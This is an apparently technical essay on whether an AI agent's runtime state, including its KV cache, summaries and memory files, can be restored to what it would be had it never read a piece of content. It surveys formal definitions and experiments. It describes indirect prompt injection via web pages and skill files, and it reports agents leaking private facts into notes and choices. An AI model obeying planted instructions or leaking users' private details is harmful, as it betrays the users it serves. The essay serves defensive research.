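# Can an AI agent be made provably uninfluenced by content it has already read?

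## How an agent reads, and where the content goes

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a web search or a booking system, reading what comes back and choosing its next step. Sometimes it reads something it should not act on, such as a password that a colleague pasted into the wrong field or a web page instruction written to hijack any agent that visits. The agent has usually carried on working by the time anyone notices. Deleting the text from the record is easy, but it is much harder to put the agent into the state it would have been in had it never read the text, and harder still to prove that this has been done. The difficulty depends on where the text went after the agent read it.

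### From text to cached vectors

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words represented as integers. Its context is everything it can draw on when it produces the next token, including images. The model uses the context to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after the words "So long and thanks for". The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again. Two runs from the same context can therefore differ from the first token, which makes it harder to compare what an agent did with what it would otherwise have done.

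The standard design for such models is the transformer, which turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. An earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the number of layers as 12 to 96 or more. In these layers, each token's vector takes in information from the tokens before it. Jurafsky and Martin use the example "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired". A model reading from left to right reaches "it" before "tired", so the vector for "it" may have to carry information about both the chicken and the road.

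The mechanism that does this mixing is attention. At each layer the model multiplies the vector of token $i$ by three learned matrices and gets a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The query stands for what the current token is looking for, the key for what an earlier token offers as a match, and the value for what that earlier token contributes if it does match. The model compares the query with the key of every token $j$ up to and including $i$, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

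$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors, and a real model runs many such heads in parallel in every layer. The condition $j \le i$ matters most here because it prevents any token from drawing on a later one. An unwanted sentence therefore cannot affect the text before it, but it may affect any text after it.

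New tokens cannot alter the keys and values of old ones, so the software computes these once and stores them in the KV cache, which holds one set of key and value vectors per token and layer. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) divides the work into two phases. In prefill, the model processes the given text and fills the cache. In decoding, it generates one token at a time, comparing each new token's query with the whole cache before adding that token's own entry.

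The cache is large. It takes up

$$2 \times L \times H \times D \times S \times b$$

bytes, where $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ the number of key-value heads, $D$ the size of each head, $S$ the number of tokens and $b$ the bytes per number; the 2 is there because keys and values each need their own space. For a model with 70 billion parameters, in the configuration that Li and colleagues use, this comes to about 320 KiB per token, or 40 GiB for a context of 128,000 tokens. One stray sentence of twenty tokens would fill roughly 6 MiB. None of it is text, so nobody can search it for a word and strike the word out.

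### The loop around the model

On its own, a language model only continues text. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines an agent as a model "autonomously using tools in a loop", and the loop is ordinary software. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software assembles a prompt and sends it to the model, which outputs either a reply to the user or a tool call. If it outputs a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times for a single user request.

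An agent mostly reads text that its user never typed and probably never saw. *Context engineering* (He, 2026) measured the context of a research agent after it had worked through eight review documents. File contents made up 96.3% of the roughly 335,000 tokens, and the user's words made up 0.1%.

The loop adds new content to the end of the context and leaves earlier content unchanged, which saves money. A provider can reuse a KV cache for a new request only up to the first token where the new prompt differs from the old one. It skips prefill for the matching part, which cuts the cost per token by up to about 90%, according to *Tutti* (2026), a proposal for keeping caches on solid-state drives. Codex is designed to preserve this match. Bolin explains that when a user changes the working directory mid-session, the software appends a message about the change and leaves the earlier, now incorrect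 message as it was.

Reuse has also made the cache last longer. Servers used to delete it when a request finished. Li and colleagues describe systems that now move it between machines, store it in main memory or on disk, and share it among requests that begin with the same text. The vectors computed from a sentence may therefore remain on a provider's hardware after the conversation ends.

Each model has a maximum context length. When the text nears that limit, the software has the model write a summary and continues from it, a step engineers call compaction. Anthropic's programming interface does this by default at 150,000 tokens, according to He. In the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect framework, the default is 90% of the maximum, according to the institute's guide *Compaction*. Parts of the summary may be unreadable. In Codex, it includes an encrypted item that Bolin says "preserves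 the model's latent understanding of the original conversation", so a user cannot read that item to check whether it kept a particular fact.

A gentler way to save space is what He calls tool-result clearing, which replaces old tool outputs with short placeholders and leaves everything else unchanged. This deletes the raw text but keeps anything the model has already written based on it.

Agents also write to places outside the context. Many keep notes in memory files and read them again, sometimes weeks later in another session. Some give part of a job to a sub-agent, which starts with a fresh context and returns a summary of perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, according to Anthropic. Agents send messages, change files and spend money as well.

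Runtime state means what the running agent carries forward and the software could in principle rebuild: the KV cache, the transcript, summaries, plans and working memory. It does not include sent emails.

### Ten turns with a travel agent

Suppose a company uses an agent to arrange business trips, and a turn is one pass round the agent's loop. In the first three turns the agent takes down the dates and finds flights. At turn 4 it looks up the traveller's profile, which contains a sentence about the traveller's medical condition that the personnel office pasted into the wrong box. Nobody mentions it. At turn 6 the agent writes a summary of the trip so far that includes the line "should stay close to medical care". At turn 7 it picks a hotel two streets from a hospital, calls it "well located", and books it. In turns 8 to 10 it arranges a transfer to that hotel, finds a restaurant nearby and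 sends the itinerary to the traveller's manager.

Then the personnel office rings up and asks for the sentence to be taken out. The sentence is the target, the particular content whose influence is to go. Anything the agent produced after reading it counts as a derived artifact, whether or not the sentence made a difference to it. By now the condition has, or may have, an effect in all of these places:

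| Place | What is there | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The sentence itself, inside the tool result | Turn 4 |
| KV cache, at the sentence's own tokens | Keys and values computed from the sentence | Turn 4 |
| KV cache, at every later token | Keys and values of tokens that could attend to the sentence | Turn 4 |
| Summary | A paraphrase that does not name the condition | Turn 6 |
| Memory file | The same paraphrase, if the agent saved its notes | Turn 6 |
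| Plan | A ranking of hotels by distance from a hospital | Turn 7 |
| The booking | A reservation in the hotel's own system | Turn 7 |
| Later steps | A transfer, a restaurant and an itinerary that all presuppose the hotel | Turns 8 to 10 |

A search for the name of the condition would find only the first row. The third row is the least intuitive. It follows from how layers stack, because a later token's keys and values come from a vector that already contains information from earlier tokens.

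In this example the context was far from full, so the old turns stayed in it after turn 6. If the software had compacted them, the original sentence would no longer have been in the context, but the agent might well have booked the same hotel based on the summary alone.

Turn 7 is close to a situation tested in *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026). The agents browse the web for a user who has told them, "Don't tell any website about my other accounts or my personal details." On one site, the agent comes across a private fact, such as the user's occupation. On a second site, it has a task to do, and the page offers one option for each possible occupation plus a general option that works just as well. Across six models and 7,630 sessions, the agents picked the option that matched the fact 61.1% of the time. They took the general option in 31.2% of sessions, compared with 87.2%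 for agents that had not visited the first site. This comparison is evidence that reading the fact influenced the choice, since a simple preference for one of the options would have shown up in both groups.

A medical fact might have made the agents more careful, but the experiment did not include a diagnosis. When the secret was which health provider held the user's records, it hardly leaked at all, and the agents typed in the details by hand in 88.1% of sessions. But the name of the user's bank leaked just as little, so the agents seem more cautious about naming the user's accounts than about health.

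Shahriar and colleagues also give a reason to worry about turn 6. Agents wrote the private fact into their notes in 93.3% of sessions when the first chore required it, and still did so in 25.5% when it did not. The travel agent falls in the second group, because it had no use for the condition. Once the fact was in the notes, it leaked more than 80% of the time in both groups.

A smaller experiment is even closer to the hotel example. In *Forgetting Without Restarting*, Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026) had an agent read that the user wanted to avoid one of two near-equivalent providers. The user then revoked that preference, and the agent chose between the two. Agents whose state had not been cleaned avoided that provider every time, while agents that had never read the preference avoided it 32% of the time. The reason never appeared in the output. The experiment had only 30 episodes, each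 run with the options in both orders, and the main test model, Llama-3.1-8B, is small, but the gap is too wide to attribute to chance.

Sometimes the influence is visible in the reply. *HUSH-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave four models ordinary requests and a history containing one sensitive disclosure. Asked for a low-key Saturday plan, an assistant might bring up the user's gender transition and support group. On a scale from 0 to 100 for unrequested use of the history, the models scored at most 0.3 without access to it. With access, three of them scored between 51.3 and 83.0, and the fourth between 8.9 and 26.6. The scale measures only what is visible in the reply, so it would probably not have flagged a hotel that the agent described as "well located".

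### Why anyone wants content out

The diagnosis was pasted by accident, and the usual fear with accidents is that the agent will repeat the secret to someone or write it into a file that others can read. Yao and colleagues add two other reasons to remove content. One is withdrawn consent, as when a user revokes permission to use a home address mid-session. The agent was entitled to the address when it read it and may have used it properly for several turns. The user now objects to further use, so an agent that doesn't mention the address but keeps choosing shops near it has not complied.

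The remaining case is the planted instruction, or indirect prompt injection. An attacker puts text into a web page or a tool result, hoping the agent will obey it. Yao and colleagues regard this as the common case, and the user typically never sees it happen. The agent reads the page and moves on, and a detector flags the text later. *KVEraser* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that imports a skill file (a set of ready-made instructions for some task) and keeps working from the cached context before anything flags the commands hidden in the file. It also mentions harmless versions of the same problem, such as a retrieved passage that turns out to be out of date. In this case the operator wants the planted text to have no influence on the agent's next actions, and keeping that text secret hardly matters.

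In each case, the agent should ideally behave as its twin would. The twin is a hypothetical agent that received all the same inputs except the target.

Most machine unlearning research tries to remove the influence of training data from a model's weights, the billions of numbers that are fixed in training and shared by every user of the model. Developers can do this exactly by retraining without the data, or approximately by further training, but the approximate results are hard to verify. Reading doesn't change the weights. Jurafsky and Martin write that with a prompt, "what changes is just the context and the activations in the network". The travel agent's weights were the same at turn 10 as at turn 1, so the influence has to be removed from its runtime state. Yao and colleagues see an advantage in this because software can rerun the steps that built a runtime state, so exact removal may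 take only a few repeated turns instead of retraining a large model from scratch.

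## What it means never to have seen something

To prove that an agent is in its twin's state, we must describe the twin precisely enough that two people would build the same thing from the description. "The same inputs except the target" is too vague because it doesn't specify which random numbers the twin gets, how the rest of the world responds to it, or whether a blank space counts as an input.

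### The twin as a sequence of states

Yao and colleagues treat the agent as a machine that moves from state to state. Let $R_t$ be the runtime state after step $t$, and let $o_t$ be whatever arrives from outside at that step, such as a user's message or a tool's result. Then

$$R_t = F(R_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad t = 1, \dots, T$$

where $F$ covers everything that happens within a step, both the model's computation and the software around it. Text that the agent writes for itself belongs to the state. The travel agent's summary is therefore part of $R_6$, while the hotel's confirmation reaches it as an observation.

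The target $z$ first arrives at step $\tau$. The twin starts from the same initial state and receives the observations $o_t^{-z}$, which match $o_t$ at every step except $\tau$, where $z$ is missing. Its states follow from the same rule:

$$R_t^{-z} = F(R_{t-1}^{-z}, o_t^{-z})$$

For the travel agent, $\tau$ is 4 and $T$ is 10. The two agents share every state up to turn 3, and from turn 4 onwards any part of the state may differ. A removal operation $U$ takes the agent's final state and the target, and it is exact if

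$$U(R_T, z) = R_T^{-z}$$

This requires more than removing the medical sentence. The twin also wrote a summary and chose a hotel, and the repaired agent must have the same summary and the same choice. In one baseline, Yao and colleagues deleted the target and everything derived from it but regenerated nothing. Their tests found no leak, but the agent's next tool calls still differed from the twin's. On a measure of that difference, where 0 is a match, it scored 0.22, compared with 0.37 for an agent that had removed nothing.

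When the model samples its output at random, Yao and colleagues relax the definition. Write $P(\cdot \mid R)$ for the probabilities of everything the agent might do next from state $R$, and $D$ for some distance between two such distributions. The requirement becomes

$$D\big(P(\cdot \mid U(R_T, z)),\; P(\cdot \mid R_T^{-z})\big) \le \varepsilon$$

They leave $D$ open, and the choice matters because a $D$ that counts shared words can be small for two agents that book different hotels. The inequality also covers every question the agent could be asked, whereas an experiment tests only a few dozen. "Approximate removal" therefore usually means something weaker, that the agent behaves like the twin on the cases someone tested or trained it on.

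### Which random numbers the twin gets

As written, $F$ gives one result for each state and observation, but a model that samples can give many. The claim "the twin would have picked the hotel by the station" is therefore neither true nor false until we specify how the twin's random draws are set.

One answer is to give both agents the same dice. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, split the sampler into a fixed rule and a supply of noise. For every token $v$ in the vocabulary they draw a random number $U_v$ from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, add it to the logarithm of the model's probability $p_v$, and output the token with the largest sum:

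$$\text{token} = \arg\max_v \,(\log p_v + U_v)$$

Over many draws, this reproduces the model's probabilities exactly. Once the noise is fixed, though, the choice is deterministic. Suppose the agent gives hotel A a probability of 0.6 and hotel B 0.4, and the noise is 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B. Adding the noise to the log probabilities gives −0.31 for A and −0.42 for B, so the agent picks A. A twin with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and the same noise also picks A. A twin that gives both hotels 0.5 gets −0.49 and −0.19, so it picks B. In general, the choice changes only if another option's probability has risen relative to that of the original choice, a property that Chatzi and colleagues call counterfactual stability.

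If the original run and its twin share only a random seed, their random numbers stop lining up as soon as one text is longer than the other, because the sampler uses fresh numbers for each token. Chatzi and colleagues instead store the state of the random number generator at every output step, which takes only a few integers per token. An agent would need similar bookkeeping for every turn, since the twin's summary at turn 6 may well be shorter than the original.

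Even when all the noise is recorded, what would have happened depends on the sampler. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* that two mechanisms can produce the same probabilities but different counterfactual outcomes. Suppose three hotels have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and a sampler assigns them consecutive segments of those lengths on a line from 0 to 1, then picks the hotel whose segment contains a random point. The point 0.68 picks the second hotel. If the twin's probabilities are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the same point picks the third. A Gumbel sampler that had picked the second hotel would have picked it again, because that hotel's probability rose by the largest proportion.

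If nobody recorded the noise, Ravfogel and colleagues infer values that could have produced the text. Many values fit the same text, so the inferred twin is partly random. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses noise inferred this way to control how closely a rewritten student text resembles the original.

*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) uses a text adventure to illustrate a further difficulty for agents. The agent meets a bear and chooses option 2, which is to hide. In another scene it meets a lion, and option 2 is to face it. Reusing the noise inferred from the first choice makes option 2 more likely in the second scene, although the agent had just shown caution. The paper proposes comparing the meanings of actions instead of their tokens, which is sensible but requires somebody to decide which meanings count.

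Exact removal avoids most of these difficulties. Two equal states give equal outputs under any sampler if both get the same noise, so we can test an operation without settling what the agent "would really have done". Yao and colleagues compared their replayed agent with one that had run without the target from the start, using matched seeds and a setting that keeps sampling random. The outputs were identical, token for token, in all 450 draws. An agent rebuilt from a transcript with the target's text blacked out matched the agent that had run without the target in 1% of draws.

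### Not saying, not revealing, not using

Someone who claims that an agent has forgotten something may mean that the agent does not say it, that nobody can extract it from the agent, that it does not affect what the agent does, or that the agent's state is the same as if it had never read it. People easily confuse these claims, but each can be true while the next is false.

Yao and colleagues told agents to forget the target and then gave them an ordinary task. In one of their three test suites, the target never came up during the task, but at least one of six elicitation probes recovered it from the same agents in every episode. Asking "what were you told to forget?" was enough to recover it in 87% to 100% of cases, depending on the suite.

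Content that nobody can recover may still influence the agent. Suppose all that remains of the diagnosis is the ranking of hotels by distance from a hospital. Nobody could recover the diagnosis from that ranking, because a dozen conditions or an elderly companion would explain it equally well, but it still determines where the traveller sleeps. In the experiment with the revoked preference, Yao and colleagues also deleted the source but kept the agent's own notes. Those agents still avoided the provider in 80% of episodes, far more often than the clean reference did, and again without giving the reason.

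A model's behaviour may not show what its internal state retains. Russinovich (2026), in *What the Model Cannot See*, trained models to ignore any text between certain markers. One of them denied having seen the text, but a simple classifier applied to its internal vectors recovered the content 57% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. This matters even if the model behaves correctly because, as Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2022) point out in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, a system that satisfied a rule about behaviour alone could still publish its stored state later. A guarantee about the state also covers uses that nobody has thought of yet.

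### Older definitions of the same idea

Computer security has used the trick of deleting an input and comparing the results for more than forty years. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, say that one group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second can see. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, writes this in a form close to the transition model above. Let $\alpha$ be a sequence of actions, $run$ the function that carries them out from the initial state $s_0$, and $a$ a last action by an observer $v$. The function $purge$ deletes from $\alpha$ every action by someone who must not influence $v$. The system is secure if, for every $\alpha$ and $a$,

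$$output(run(s_0, \alpha), a) = output(run(s_0, purge(\alpha, v)), a)$$

Here $purge$ corresponds to omitting $z$, and all other inputs stay the same. The words "for every" make noninterference a property of the whole system from the start, so the medical sentence could never have influenced the hotel. Removal concerns only one history, and it allows the agent to use the content until someone objects. Noninterference also compares only what the observer sees, so hidden parts of the state may still differ.

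Differential privacy, a standard from statistics, tolerates a little influence. It compares the results of a computation with and without one person's data, and requires for every possible outcome $E$ that

$$P(E) \le e^{\varepsilon} Q(E) + \delta$$

and the same with $P$ and $Q$ exchanged, where $P$ and $Q$ are the two distributions. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, no outcome may be more than about 10.5% likelier in one case than in the other. (This $\varepsilon$ limits a ratio and is not the $\varepsilon$ in the definition by Yao and colleagues, which limits whatever distance one chose.) If each item has almost no influence to begin with, there is almost nothing to remove. But a travel agent that barely reacted to any one thing it read would not get the dates right. The protection also thins out for groups. As Cohen and colleagues note, if everyone whose data trained such a model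 asks to leave, the model may go on working as well as before, whereas one trained on nobody's data would be useless.

Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, define deletion by what must hold after a person requests it. Before the request, the organisation that collects the data may let its state depend on the data in any way. Afterwards, its memory and everything other parties have seen must be distributed almost exactly as in a world where the person had sent no data and made no request. Everyone else in that world may act differently in response to what they see there.

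That freedom makes the definition very strict. If Bob has read Alice's post on a public noticeboard, deleting it later cannot undo his having read it, so the noticeboard cannot meet the definition however well it deletes. Garg and colleagues accept that under their definition the collector must not pass on the data at all, and they offer a conditional version for cases where the recipients can delete it too.

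Cohen and colleagues think this rules out too much. Their version replays other people's messages to the system word for word, without Alice, so if Bob copied her post and posted it under his own name, his copy stays. Unlike Yao and colleagues, they don't require the state after deletion to equal the state the twin would have reached with the same random numbers. It is enough that other random numbers, about as likely, would have led to that state without Alice. Their example is a system that starts from a random string of bits and combines it with each message by flipping bits. Its final state looks equally random whether or not Alice took part, so it satisfies the definition without deleting anything.

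### Whose later inputs?

The disagreement between these two definitions of deletion matters a great deal for agents. One can compare the agent with a twin that receives the same later inputs, or with one that receives the inputs the twin's own actions would have produced. Yao and colleagues use the first comparison, setting $o_t^{-z} = o_t$ at every step other than $\tau$.

| Definition | What must match | What happens to other parties' inputs |
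|---|---|---|
| Noninterference (Goguen and Meseguer) | What an observer sees, in every possible run | They stay the same |
| Differential privacy | The probability of every outcome, within a factor | The rest of the data stays the same |
| Deletion as Garg and colleagues define it | The collector's memory and what everyone else has seen | They change freely |
| Deletion as Cohen and colleagues define it | The system's state, up to a plausible change of random numbers | They stay the same |
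| Exact removal (Yao and colleagues) | The agent's runtime state | They stay the same |

Reusing the logged inputs is practical because no log contains the inputs that would have arrived otherwise. However, the twin can then receive inputs that don't match its own actions. At turn 7 the agent booked the hotel near the hospital and received a confirmation. Its twin might have booked the one by the station, but it would still read the confirmation from the hotel near the hospital, which it never contacted. Yao and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the later observations remain valid and that the agent has done nothing irreversible since step $\tau$. They acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover cases where people would have said something different.

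A planted instruction makes the consequences worse. Suppose a web page contains an instruction to open a second page, which the attacker also controls, and the agent reads that page as a later observation. If the operator removes only the first instruction, the twin still reads the second page, although it would never have gone there, so even an exact removal would be useless. The operator has to trace what the first page led to and name all of it as the target. The definition permits this but doesn't identify what to include.

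When someone withdraws consent, keeping later inputs fixed seems defensible because other people's words belong to them. When an attacker is involved, it is the wrong comparison unless the operator has defined the content to be removed broadly enough.

### Cases that strain the definition

If the traveller volunteers the condition at turn 8, the twin reads that message too, because the definition cuts $z$ only at step $\tau$. The agent therefore still knows the condition after an exact removal. This is correct because the target is one particular arrival of the fact, not the fact itself. An elicitation probe can therefore raise a false alarm, so Yao and colleagues also ran every probe on the clean reference and discarded those that "found" the target there. One of the discarded probes was a language model acting as judge, which reported leaks in 34% of clean cases.

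The other source may also be a disguised copy. In an example from Garg and colleagues, a user sends a name to a service, gets back a code computed from it, and stores that code with the same service as if it were unrelated data. When the user asks the service to delete the name, the service has no way to detect that it should delete the code too, and Garg and colleagues do not count keeping the code as a failure.

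Removing a fact regardless of its source is a different operation, and surprisingly hard to define. *Forgetting Formulas and Signature Elements in Epistemic States* (Becker, Kern-Isberner et al., 2021) studies forgetting in formal logic. One can forget the concept "penguin" by keeping exactly those conclusions that do not mention penguins. But when the paper applies the same requirements to forgetting whole statements, only trivial operations satisfy them.

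A request to forget can reintroduce the information it is meant to remove. "Please forget that the traveller has this condition" puts the condition back into the context and marks it as important. In the ideal world of Garg and colleagues, the requester is silent throughout, so the request has to be removed along with the data. Yao and colleagues get the same effect by sending the request to the software that manages the agent, not to the model. The software's record of the request then contains the target, or at least a pointer to it, and somebody has to decide who may read that record.

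Removing the sentence can also leave a visible gap. If the software replaces it with "[removed]", the agent knows that its traveller's profile once held something unsuitable, and it may guess what. The twin saw no such marker. Ordinary databases can have the same problem. Cohen and colleagues describe how many hash tables delete an entry by leaving a "tombstone" in its place, which reveals that there was an entry and gives a clue to which one. Deleting an entry from a plain sorted list leaves no such marker.

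Garg and colleagues consider a weaker standard, under which the system may retain a record that it deleted something but not of what it deleted. Russinovich uses a standard of this kind, in which replacing the hidden text with other text of the same length changes nothing outside it, but its position and length remain detectable. This is probably good enough for a pasted password, but the existence of a medical note in a personnel file may itself be the secret.

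I think the hardest case, which also gets the least attention, is when the decision to remove something depends on what the agent did. Say the medical sentence makes the agent choose a hotel near the hospital 80% of the time, and the twin would choose one 30% of the time. An operator looks at each booking, reruns the agent without the sentence whenever the hotel is near a hospital, and leaves the other bookings alone. Every rerun is exact, yet 24% of the final bookings (0.8 × 0.3) are near a hospital, compared with the twin's 30%. The sentence still influences the results because it affects which bookings the operator reruns.

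Cohen and colleagues show that requests chosen after watching a system can also defeat a formal guarantee. They construct a system that publishes a random string at the start. If the first entry anyone stores is that string, the system secretly keeps a full history from then on. The system almost certainly meets the guarantee when requests are fixed in advance, because nobody will guess the string. But anyone who reads the string first can store it and break the guarantee at will. People make requests of an agent after watching it, so a definition for agents has to hold for those requests.

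### What a proof could be about

Some proofs concern a procedure. For example, the replay theorem of Yao and colleagues shows that replay yields the twin's state if the randomness is fixed, the later observations are the right ones, and nothing irreversible has happened. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't establish whether a given company's agent meets these conditions.

Going further requires examining an implementation. Goguen and Meseguer insisted on checking the code against the design as well as the design against the policy. Rushby gives conditions on single steps that together guarantee noninterference for every sequence, so nobody has to check the sequences one by one. With language models, even arithmetic can be a problem. A server that processes several requests together may round its sums differently from one run to the next, so two mathematically equal states differ in the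 last digits. Russinovich tested the software that ran each of ten models for such differences and for leaks through the supposedly blocked channel.

The person whose diagnosis was pasted into the wrong box wants to know about one run on somebody else's machine. A log of that run isn't enough, because "as if it had never read this" compares the run with another in which the agent never saw the diagnosis, and that other run never took place. An honest log can show that the machine carried out a procedure about which someone has proved a theorem, but not that no other copy of the diagnosis exists. Garg and colleagues regard proving deletion to a user as impossible in general, since a dishonest collector can always keep a secret copy. The exceptions they mention require either quantum computers or a limit on the collector's storage.

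## How influence spreads through the cached computation

The repair that takes the least compute would be to delete the medical sentence's keys and values from the travel agent's KV cache and leave everything else in place. No token processed after that could attend to the sentence. But the cache would still hold the entries for all the text that followed it, which the model computed while it could still attend to the sentence. Li and colleagues, who built KVEraser to repair such caches, describe a direct route from an erased passage to the next output through the passage's own entries, which deletion closes, and an indirect route through the entries of later text, which deletion leaves open.

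### A model with two layers

The smallest model that shows the problem has two layers. Its context consists of the prefix, the target and the suffix. We assume that the suffix came from outside the agent, as a tool result does, so the twin has the same words there. (If the agent wrote the suffix, the words may differ.) We also assume that the twin has neutral text of equal length in place of the target, so that no position shifts.

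Let $x_i^{(1)}$ be the vector of token $i$ as it enters the first layer. It depends only on the token itself. Layer $\ell$ computes a key and a value from the vector it receives, and passes a new vector upwards:

$$k_i^{(\ell)} = K_\ell\big(x_i^{(\ell)}, i\big), \qquad v_i^{(\ell)} = V_\ell\big(x_i^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(\ell+1)} = F_\ell\big(x_1^{(\ell)}, \dots, x_i^{(\ell)}\big)$$

$K_\ell$ also takes the position $i$ because keys encode a token's position. $F_\ell$ covers everything that happens in the layer, which is attention followed by a step that works on each position separately (DeLise and Cromelin, 2026, *Thinking Outside the Box*).

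For a token in the prefix, $F_1$ takes in only tokens that come before the target, so the token's keys and values match the twin's in both layers. For a token in the suffix, the first-layer key and value also match, because they come from $x_i^{(1)}$, which depends only on the token and its position. The second-layer key and value come from $x_i^{(2)}$, which is $F_1$ applied to all the tokens up to $i$, including the target.

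In a made-up example, one number in each vector starts at 1 for the medical sentence and 0 for all other text. In the first layer, the later word "hotels" gives the sentence an attention weight of 0.2, and the layer adds the result to the word's own vector. The number for "hotels" is now 0.2, and it is included in the word's second-layer value. The operator then deletes the sentence's entries from both layers, and the model processes a new token. The first layer adds 0 to the new token's number, because only the deleted sentence had a nonzero number there. In the second layer, the new token gives "hotels" a weight of 0.5, which adds 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The twin's new token would have received 0.

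The software may also close the gap that the target leaves, which shifts later text to earlier positions. This changes the keys but not the values, and a fixed rotation converts a key from its old position to its new one. Positions are therefore a fairly minor problem, but correcting them does not remove the 0.1.

### From two layers to any number

The result for the prefix extends to deeper models by induction. The vectors of all prefix tokens match the twin's on entering the first layer. If they match on entering layer $\ell$, they also match on entering layer $\ell+1$, because $F_\ell$ computes each prefix token's next vector from prefix vectors only. They therefore match in every layer. Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, checked this by changing one field in a prompt and comparing the keys and values of the tokens before it, and found a difference of exactly 0.0.

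For the suffix, the induction starts at the second layer, where the vectors already depend on the target. Each layer adds its result to the vector it received, so the dependence carries upwards, and attention adds more from other suffix tokens. These contributions could cancel exactly, but that can't be relied on. Softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly zero, so some trace of the target almost always remains, however small. In a model with 36 layers, such as Qwen3-8B, the target can influence 35 of the 36 sets of keys and values stored for each later token.

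A whole agent's states also match the twin's until the target arrives. Yao and colleagues prove that nobody can certify anything the agent produces after that as independent of the target without showing which parts of the state each step actually used. The clean first-layer entries are a small exception, but they are of little use on their own.

Some models limit how far influence can travel. If every layer attends only to the last $W$ positions, each layer carries information at most $W-1$ positions forward, so DeLise and Cromelin calculate a maximum reach of

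$$R_L = L(W-1)$$

for $L$ layers. With 32 layers and a window of 512 tokens, this is 16,352 tokens. After that many further tokens, the cache of such a model cannot depend on the target, provided that nothing written in the meantime was itself based on it. An agent that writes summaries will usually break that condition. Many models also mix in layers without a window. Meta's Muse Glimmer has one after every three windowed layers, and a single layer of this kind removes the limit.

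### How much survives in practice

The derivation shows only that influence is possible. To test whether a model can use it, DeLise and Cromelin gave five models a text that began "The secret code is:", followed by a code and then filler about trees, roads and weather. The software kept only the latest 512 positions in the cache, discarding the oldest as new ones arrived. The models then had to pick the code from four candidates, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

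Just after the code's own entries became inaccessible, accuracy was 32% for Qwen2.5 0.5B, 47% for Qwen2.5 3B, 82% for Llama 3.1 8B, 97% for Mistral 7B and 100% for Muse Glimmer 30B. In a control where the models recomputed the last 512 tokens from their text, with the code just outside that span, accuracy averaged 24.4%. The cached entries of unrelated words had therefore retained information about the code. In a second version with a longer introduction, Llama fell to 56% and both Qwen models to about chance within ten tokens of the edge, while Mistral and Glimmer stayed at 89% and 96%. The published designs of Mistral and Glimmer use windowed attention, which may contribute to the difference, but they also differ from the other models in many other ways.

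A model might also fail to retrieve something that its cache still contains. Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) examined the cached vectors directly in *MEMENTO*. They trained models to reason in blocks and write a short summary after each one. The software then hides the block and keeps the summary. They inserted a random five-digit passcode into one block, then trained a small classifier to read the digits from the summaries' cached vectors. Guessing would get 10% of the digits right.

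The classifier recovered 60% to 70% of the passcode's digits from the summary written while the block was visible, although the summary's text was unrelated to the passcode. It still recovered 26.7% of the digits in an 8-billion-parameter model and 23.0% in a 32-billion-parameter model from the next summary, which was written when the model could not attend to the block. It recovered 10% from the summary written before the block, the rate expected from guessing.

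The results by layer fit the derivation. The passcode can enter the first summary's cached vectors from the second layer on, and it needs another layer to reach the next summary. There, the classifier did little better than chance at the fourth layer (10.8% in the smaller model) and reached 26.5% at the last. Influence that has to pass through intermediate tokens seems to build up over successive layers.

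The models also use the information from the blocks that remains in the summaries' vectors. When Kontonis and colleagues kept the text of the summaries but recomputed their vectors without the blocks, the share of problems solved fell from 66.1% to 50.8%. A developer who wants a capable model therefore has a reason to keep the same vectors that an operator would want to discard when removing a secret.

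### Conclusions stored in advance

Li gives evidence that models infer some of the implications of a medical condition or a planted instruction while they process the text, and store the results in the cache entries of later tokens. A passcode has no implications to infer, so later tokens can only carry it along.

The experiments use a policy rule and a changeable field. In one prompt, a customer-support agent sees that the customer's account role is "verified_admin". A policy document follows, with one relevant rule and thirty filler rules. Under the relevant rule, the agent must make no refund and escalate the case if the role is "suspended_user". The customer asks for 40 dollars back, and the model must name its next tool call. Li changes the role to "suspended_user" and compares four caches at the moment of decision, measuring how much of the resulting change in the decision each one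 reproduces.

| Cache | What the software recomputes | Decision recovered (Llama-3.1-8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Stale | Nothing | 0 by definition |
| Field only | The field's own entries | −0.028 |
| Full downstream | Everything after the field | 1.0 |
| Oracle | The whole prompt, with the new value | 1 by definition |

The derivation predicts the 1.0, since the prefix never depended on the field. The second row is more surprising because the model decides as if nothing had changed, even though the new value is in the cache, where the model can attend to it.

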